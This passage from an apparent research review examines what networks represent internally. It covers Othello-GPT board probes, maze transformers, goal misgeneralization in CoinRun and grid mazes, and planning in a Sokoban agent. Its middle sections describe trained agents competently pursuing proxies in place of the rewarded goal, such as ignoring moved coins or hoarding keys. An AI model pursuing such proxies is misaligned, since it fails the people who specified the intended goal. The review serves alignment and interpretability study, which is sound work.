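Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to its activity. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Erasing a disc left 0.02.

Othello-GPT therefore learned a variable that differs from the designers' but carries the same information. The network's version is arguably more convenient, since the rules are the same for both players and a rule stated in terms of "mine" and "yours" works on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for. The mismatch was easy to fix here because someone guessed the right labels, but a less familiar variable could be much harder to find.

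The network may track the board partly because doing so helps it predict later moves as well as the next one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward early computation that helps only with later moves. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic network, but it also predicted moves less well, so it may simply have learned less about the game.

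Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same task and found that a simple mapping could closely align their internal activity. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. But the alignment mainly shows that the models resemble each other, and they could all share a representation that isn't quite a board. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves at once, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%.

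### A board built from small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, concludes that Othello-GPT probably tracks the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. A person writing a program to track the board would apply the same flipping rule after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time.

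Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from that analysis, a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may well have captured the discs below it. But it doesn't depend on who owned those discs, and the move may have captured discs along a different line. Other neurons would then have to correct the mistake.

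Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using the state of the board, the last move and the discs it flipped to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Replacing the neurons that were described well with their trees hardly affected the network's predictions, but removing those neurons made the predictions much worse.

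They also switched off the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons contribute to predicting moves that are legal because of the pattern they appear to detect. In most of those positions, though, the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

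The evidence for small rules is compatible with the evidence for a board, because the rules explain how the network arrives at a board that a probe can read. The rules make it less likely that the network follows one general procedure that would work equally well in every position, though Lin and colleagues can't rule out that it also has one. One commenter on their analysis suggested that a collection of rules may be close to the best that a network with this design can do.

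The network may not always need the board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where a probe could read every square correctly with the first layer where the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board was, and this became more common as the game went on. A simpler calculation may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still changed the predictions largely as expected, with 0.112 errors versus 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and some quicker method.

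### Enough of the board to find the legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a different question. If a network has learned to think of Othello in terms of boards, it should also use boards when it learns something new. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, looks at how a network generalises from a small amount of new data:

1. They assign each board a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
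2. They train the network further on 100 examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
3. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

They calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R-IB is high if the network treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes between different boards. The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. The table compares networks that first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights.

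| Network | R-IB: random start → trained on Othello | D-IB: random start → trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves made four of the five networks more consistent about the same board, but didn't change the transformer's consistency. It also made every network worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't rely on the board when they learn new tasks, even though their top predictions are legal at least about 90% of the time.

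The second score may be too strict. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that represented every square perfectly might treat them as similar, which would lower its D-IB. The first score, 0.703, doesn't have this problem and is still well short of 1. But a network that represents the board could score well below 1, because it can also represent the order of the moves, and the new training could use either. The test measures whether the board dominates what a network learns next. The test sequences also covered only the first ten moves of a game.

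Vafa and colleagues trained networks further to output the whole board, and the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. These networks don't generalise by board, but they had recovered "enough of" it to find the legal moves. This fits their original training, which required them to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves only to predict later moves. Value equivalence similarly allows a model to drop whatever doesn't affect future reward.

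To test this explanation, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal next moves and pairs whose legal moves also differed. In every network, predictions were more alike for boards with the same legal moves, and the difference was statistically significant. This supports the explanation, although boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways. Comparing pairs that differ in the same number of squares would help separate the effect of legal moves from the effect of other similarities.

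These results conflict less with the probe results than they seem to. A probe that is 99.6% accurate per square would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴) if errors on different squares were independent. The probes also read a frozen network, whereas Vafa and colleagues trained the network further. A network could represent the board mostly accurately and still use other information to learn new tasks.

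### What happens when someone breaks the rules

A network that represents the board accurately at each moment may still not follow the rules for changing it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games from its own predictions, and 885 were legal throughout. They also tested whether its activity responds correctly to individual flips by comparing two legal moves from the same position, one that flipped a certain disc and one that didn't. The probe's log-odds that the disc was "mine" rather than "theirs" differed by about 14 between the two moves, a factor of more than a million in the odds.

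They then replaced moves in real games with illegal moves of three kinds: those on an occupied square, those that capture nothing, and those that only the opponent could legally make. A linear probe of layer 5 ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 94% of the time. Another probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares. This is surprising because whether a square is empty is the easiest fact about the board to compute, and Nanda and colleagues could read it with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. Perhaps this fact is of little use to the network once a square has been played, since legal games never repeat a square.

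Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples, by measuring how much the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. This ranked illegal moves above legal ones only about 68% of the time. None of these tests shows that the network uses a signal for "illegal move". Its training data contained only legal games, so the signal these tests detect may partly reflect how unusual the sequence of moves is.

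The training games probably matter a great deal. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and others (2024) found that a network trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. A network trained on random games didn't have these problems. Experts play only a narrow range of moves, so a network can predict many of them from familiar sequences without working out the board.

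In 2026, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed the tensor product probe, which tests whether a network represents all squares in a similar way. An ordinary linear probe learns separate weights for every square and label, while a tensor product probe builds the weights by combining a vector for the square with a vector for what is on it. Cao and colleagues got 99.2% accuracy from a tensor product probe with 56,582 parameters and 99.4% from an ordinary one with 98,304.

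The structured probe saves less than it appears to, because a probe that chooses among three labels needs only two independent sets of weights per square, or 512 × 64 × 2 = 65,536 numbers. The structured probe uses just 14% fewer. If it worked with far fewer numbers, that would suggest the network has something close to the human idea of a board, where any square can hold any kind of disc. A 14% saving is weak evidence of such a shared format.

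### Finding the walls of a maze

Editing Othello-GPT's activations along a probe's direction worked almost perfectly, but the same method failed in transformers that solve mazes, even though probes could decode the maze. These transformers learn from written examples that list which neighbouring cells are connected, then give the start, the target and the shortest path between them. The maze agent in the next section was instead trained by reinforcement learning.

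In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to reconstruct the walls of a whole maze from the network's activity at a single point, just before it begins the path. But the network's paths often went through walls. In one set of 6 by 6 mazes, their best network reached the target 99.2% of the time and followed a valid path 84.0% of the time. In 7 by 7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes it had trained on, it reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its paths were valid. So even when a probe can recover the walls from a network's activity, the network may still produce paths that cross them.

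Attempts to edit these walls along the probes' directions failed. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked for the connections with sparse autoencoders, which find features in a network's activity without researchers having to choose them in advance. They studied two new transformers, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and examined the activity at the semicolon that follows each connection in the list.

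In the second network, which they call Terry, a single feature represented each connection. In the first, called Stan, each connection involved two features. One was specific to the connection, and the other was a general feature that appeared at semicolons for all connections. A linear probe can detect the connection by combining the two:

probe direction = specific feature + some of the general feature

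Pushing the activity along this direction changes both features. This might add the intended connection but also disturb the general feature, which the network uses for other connections. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures. Their explanation is plausible, but they found the two features in a new network, not in the ones where the edits had failed.

When the researchers edited the autoencoder's features instead, the paths changed as intended in many cases. Switching on the feature for a connection made Stan, 35% of the time, act as though that connection existed. Switching features on generally worked better than switching them off. All of Stan's removal tests failed because the mazes had more connections than Stan had seen in training, so it couldn't handle them even before the edit. However, Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added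 inside the network, even though it failed when they added one to the written list.

Probes and edits also disagree outside mazes. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) describes networks that predict what comes next in a simple simulated world called Rayworld. Probes could read positions from the networks' activity, but edits based on those probes failed, while another editing method succeeded. A network may therefore use a variable even when an edit fails, because the researchers may have changed its activity in the wrong direction.

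## Is the object that earns the reward represented as a goal?

Game designers usually tie the reward to one object, such as a coin or a piece of cheese. If a trained network represents any object the designers think matters, we would expect it to represent this one. But agents trained to reach a coin tend to run past it when someone moves it, and the evidence conflicts on whether their networks encode the coin at all. In a maze agent trained to reach cheese, researchers found activity that tracks the cheese and affects where the agent goes, although the agent often goes somewhere else.

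### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies, buzzsaws and pits to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

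For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in new conditions, an agent competently pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. This differs from the more familiar failure in which an agent in a strange situation stops acting sensibly. In many of the altered Atari games, scores alone couldn't distinguish the two failures.

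To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

η is the probability given to each goal or rule in advance, and a fixed rule determines the agent's action only from what is directly ahead. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the goal explanation than under the rule explanation. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that headed for the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the rule explanation, where lower means more probable. For paths that imitated a loss of skill, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments,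 so the claim about CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behavior.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An agent could get many of these coins by simply running right and bumping into them. A crude comparison agent, which switched at random between three ways of moving right, got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

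The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, since the random error with 50,000 levels is about 0.2 points. But it may not have anything to do with the coin. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably survived longer and passed more coins, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. They also show a level in which the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

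As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues instead used how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even the agents that had never encountered a moved coin in training missed the visible coin less often than this. If the baseline agent was equally skilful, seeing the coin must have had some effect. It is therefore fair to say that the agents ignored the coin in most runs, but perhaps not in all.

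### To the right, or to the wall?

The agent could be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it could just be moving right. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's policy and its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different things, although PPO trains the two together. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference.

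They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, so a policy that maximized this estimate would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

Because the policy and the critic make separate mistakes, it is harder to speak of a single goal for such an agent. The critic only guides training, so behaviour during play depends on the policy's tendency to move right. But if training had continued with moved coins, the critic's mistake would have influenced what the policy learned next.

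### How many moved coins does it take?

In ordinary CoinRun, an agent earns the same reward whether it runs right or goes for the coin, just as a Pong agent does whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. Langosco and colleagues separated the two behaviors in CoinRun by placing some of the coins at random during training. When they did this in only 2% of levels, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and doing it in more levels reduced the misses further.

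The replication suggests how small a penalty this was. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of moved coins, and 2% of coins are moved, then it loses only

0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.8%

of the reward available.

Agents need more examples in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid mazes and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and agents learned to go to the cheese when the two were apart in about 1% of levels.

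The third maze also needed about 10%. It was based on a game by Langosco and colleagues in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening chests earns reward. Their agent trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good idea. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

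Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may not teach an agent the intended goal if only a few levels distinguish it from a substitute. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If a share α of the levels separates the goal from its substitute, always pursuing the substitute lowers the average reward by at most α. So if α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that does this. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and which policy the agent learns also depends on which one is easier to learn.

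Their remedy is to choose training levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible reward in the level − the agent's reward

An agent that walks to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the method keeps returning to such levels. With the cheese moved in only 1% of the original levels, every version of the method produced agents that went for the cheese, while ordinary training didn't. The most advanced version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely feasible. When the same method had to estimate that reward from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

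The method needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without one. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), used pictures from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Both fitted the original training, and nothing in the original rewards favoured either. A person chose the second, and after further practice the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

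### Does the network encode the coin?

An agent might run past the coin because its network encodes the coin but the policy doesn't use that information, or because the network discards the information. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, infer that the network discards it.

One study tested whether an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun could avoid misgeneralization by asking for help from an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins. At first, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

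To see how well a method of asking could work at best, Trinh and colleagues trained another policy, directly on levels with moved coins, to decide at each step which of the two agents should act. One version of this policy received the raw image, while the other received only the original agent's features, meaning the activity of the layer just before that agent's output.

| Helper policy's input | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
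|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Original agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The version given the raw image clearly used the coin as its cue to ask for help. The version given the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there, which worked well because many of the coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

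The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the experiment didn't include a probe trained to detect the coin. The helper policy was trained to earn reward and had found a good strategy that didn't require the coin, so its training did little to make it use any faint trace of the coin in the features. The result also covers only the last layer before the output. As with the PPO agents that won at Pong, a network could detect an object in an earlier layer and discard that information before the last one. At most, the experiment shows that information about the coin wasn't easy to use at that layer.

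Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did find a representation of the coin in another CoinRun agent. For *Understanding RL Vision*, they trained a PPO agent on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps. They measured how much each part of a hidden layer's activity raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward, and grouped activity that tended to have similar effects. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, one group responded strongly to coins and usually raised the estimate. Other groups responded to buzzsaws or enemies.

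One of the network's mistakes supports this reading. The critic's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape appeared in the background next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network mistook the shape for a coin.

The researchers tested the buzzsaw feature more rigorously by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received it. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws were made invisible instead, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must also have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers did not run such a test for the coin. The coin feature affected the critic, but that doesn't show that the policy used the feature to decide where to go.

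### Why the two studies differ

The difference in layers may be enough to explain the disagreement. Hilton and colleagues found the coin represented in the middle of the network, along with the other objects, while Trinh and colleagues looked at the end of theirs. Hilton and colleagues also used a smaller network, designed to be easier to interpret, and a slightly different version of the game.

Hilton and colleagues searched for features in ordinary levels, where a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end. They point out that this makes the effects of the coin and the wall on the critic's estimate ambiguous. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same result in ordinary levels. A feature can therefore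 respond to coins and raise the estimate without the coin having any special importance to the agent.

When researchers later ran this agent in levels with moved coins, it ignored them too. They repeated the search for features in those levels and found several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that clearly detected coins alone. The levels came from the other version of the game, which may partly explain this result. Still, the most likely explanation is that the network detected coins in their usual surroundings and had no reliable way of detecting them elsewhere.

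This fits a hypothesis from Hilton and colleagues, who suspect that networks develop features people can recognise mainly for things that vary during training. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis far from proven. CoinRun varies the layout of platforms and enemies from level to level, but in ordinary training the coin is always at the end, so there was little reason for a network to learn "coin" separately from "end of the level".

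Training a probe at every layer to predict the coin's position, using levels where the coin has been moved, would answer most of this question. The results would need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

### Yellow, or a line?

Sometimes the rewarded object is visible and its position varies, but it's unclear which of its properties the agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent seems to have learned to look for something yellow.

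Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and found that an agent's choice between a gem and a line could depend on the line's colour. They first noticed that shrinking the picture for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of them preferred a green line to the gem.

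An agent that looked for yellow should reject a green line as readily as a red one. The agents, however, don't receive "yellow". They receive three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and pure yellow is bright in the first two. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | bright | bright |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright |
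| Red line | bright | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright |

The yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent needs only one of them to find it. An agent that uses the green grid can't see a red line, so it will go for the gem instead. It can see both a green line and the gem, so shape can affect which of those it chooses. If the agent uses the red grid, it will go for the gem over a green line, and shape can affect its choice when the line is red.

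Training rewards both methods equally. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds that differed only in random seed, and the agents split about evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green ones. This preference predicted how each agent chose between the yellow gem and the red line, with an R² of 0.56. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

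Many of these agents had therefore learned a variable that the designers would never have listed, such as "bright in the green grid". This variable worked perfectly in training and looked like a preference for yellow in the first test. Only the test with a line of another colour distinguished it from that preference.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects with various colours and shapes, and found that shape usually influenced later choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest. This differs from results in which colour mattered more, possibly because these agents saw larger pictures with different shapes and colours. The pattern comes from only 12 agents, each trained to reach one object, with a single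 random seed.

Altogether, Brown and Young trained 108 agents, 12 of them in a single stage and the other 96 in two stages, each with its own goal object. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had encountered in training. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

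Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair with 89.73% accuracy. The agents had fairly consistent rankings of the objects, even though training had never required them to rank objects.

Those rankings also depended on goals from earlier training. In Brown and Young's model, an object's score is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and training on an object raises both values until the total is high enough. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which all values start at 0, the total has to reach 2, and every property is equally easy to learn:

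1. The agent trains to reach a red cross. Red and cross both rise to 1.
2. It then trains to reach a red ring. The ring already scores 1 because it is red, so training only has to add another 1, which it divides equally. Red rises to 1.5 and ring to 0.5.
3. The value of cross is still 1. A red cross now scores 2.5 and a red ring only 2, so the agent would choose the cross more often, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

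The real agents behaved broadly this way. Properties of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, and a property shared by both goals left less value for the new one. The full model also lets some properties be easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect.

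These scores measure behaviour, so they don't show that the network contains a number for "red" or "cross", or any separate record of the agent's goal.

### Channels that track the cheese

The best evidence from inside a network comes from a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. They trained 15 agents to reach a piece of cheese, each with the cheese in a different-sized region in the top right of the maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner square, or within a 2-by-2 region, did not pursue it when it was farther from the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the agent trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region.

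In a test on about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate at some point, the agent reached the cheese in 71.4%. In the others, it usually went towards the corner, though in some it reached neither.

A simple statistical model using three distances correctly predicted 82.4% of the agent's choices, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would choose the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the walk to it was short, and also when the cheese was close in a straight line, even with the length of the walk held constant. An agent looking for the shortest route would have no use for the straight-line distance, so Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

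About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

To check whether the agent used the 11 channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely action where the routes separate changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place, it changed in 40%. This is good evidence that the channels influence the agent mainly by representing where the cheese is, although the 11% suggests they carry some other information too.

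The result is weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same, while swapping 11 other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The effects are probably small partly because most squares in a maze offer only one sensible way forward, wherever the cheese is.

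In the most striking test, Mini and colleagues chose a target square and set the matching number in one cheese channel to 5.5, leaving the other 32,767 numbers in that layer unchanged. The agent often walked towards the target and ignored the real cheese, as the hypothesis predicted.

The control was far from complete. The edit worked less well for targets farther from the agent's usual path to the top right corner. To measure success, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of all n correct steps to the target and took the nth root:

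path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. At a score of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), though it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

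### Knowing where the cheese is, or wanting it

The channels show that the network represents the cheese and uses its location. It is less clear whether they represent the cheese *as a goal*. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent played made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the examples they examined, it behaved as though the cheese weren't there. But adding the vector did not make it pursue the cheese more.

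The results fit better with a vector that marks the presence of cheese at a certain place than with one that measures how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, since adding more of the latter should have had some effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Something else in the network has to determine whether the agent goes to the marked place, and the researchers didn't find that mechanism. Adding another vector they found made the agent more likely to head for the top right corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there.

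An agent can therefore represent an object clearly, and act on that representation, without reliably pursuing the object. A probe for the cheese would probably have succeeded whether or not the agent went to the cheese.

The training conditions may explain why this network tracks its target better than the CoinRun agents seem to. Going to the top right brought the agent near the cheese, but it still had to find the cheese among 25 squares. The CoinRun agents had nothing left to find once they reached the wall. One could test this explanation by looking for cheese channels in the agent trained with the cheese always in the same square.

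### Looking for goals in other networks

A more sceptical view is that networks may not store goal-directedness at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Linear and nonlinear probes both failed to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. The paper argues that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways.

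The experiment gives reason not to expect every network to store its goal in the same place. But it provides little evidence about whether one can find a goal in a particular network's *activity*, which is where Mini and colleagues found the cheese. The networks in the experiment were also classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and don't pursue an object.

Networks trained to predict what others will do show some evidence of representing goals in their activity. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without labels for the current subgoal. Linear probes for the subgoal rose in accuracy from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Tracking the subgoal presumably helps to predict the next action. However, the probes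 were still wrong about half the time, and representing another agent's subgoal is not the same as having that subgoal.

An agent might also miss its goal because its internal map puts the goal in the wrong place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines this possibility in language models that navigate a grid towards a goal square. The researchers used probes to reconstruct a map from a model's activity, then compared the model's moves with the best moves for that map rather than for the real grid. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness. The goal's location also became harder to decode after the model wrote out its reasoning.

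This comparison would also be useful for CoinRun, where it could distinguish an agent that represents the coin in the wrong place from one that ignores it. But the comparison depends heavily on the probe. The decoded maps were blurry, which could be due to a weak probe as easily as to a model that represents the layout poorly. Changing the model's activity to move the goal on its internal map would be a better test, but the study ran only preliminary experiments of this kind.

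## Do agents plan in terms of the game's objects?

The cheese channels in the maze agent mark where the cheese is, but the researchers didn't find what determines whether the agent goes there. In the puzzle game Sokoban, by contrast, researchers can read an agent's planned route for each box from its internal activity, change the route, and explain much of how the network builds it.

### Boxes that can't be pulled

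In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent loses a little reward at every step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 when all four boxes are in place.

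In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). It has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers the same size as the board. The network updates all the layers three times before every move, and each round is called a tick. Small filters, or kernels, calculate each square's new value mainly from the squares around it.

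After 250 million steps of training on reward alone, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. Its input already labels every object, as AlphaZero's does, so the researchers probed for the future, with two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

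Each question has five possible answers, including "never". The table shows the F1 score averaged over the five answers, using the network's second layer.

| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network activity, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw observation, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network activity, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

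The one-square observation is a weak control because it leaves out nearby walls and targets. The 3 by 3 observation is a fairer one, and the network's activity still does much better. Reading the network's activity at nine squares instead of one hardly helps, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at the matching place in its own grid.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, one for each of the next ten steps. Probes that read a whole layer predicted these moves only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The agent seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

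### Does the agent really plan?

The researchers use "planning" to mean forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating their consequences, and using the result to choose what to do. A probe can predict an agent's future pushes even if the agent doesn't plan and only has good habits.

One test made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks before it moved. The routes that the probes decoded became more accurate over those ticks. In pictures, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. The agent also formed routes in levels where it wasn't on the board. When a new wall blocked a route, the agent found another, but it sometimes failed to use a shortcut that opened when a wall disappeared. These are selected examples in levels built for the purpose, so they show what the agent can do rather than what it usually does.

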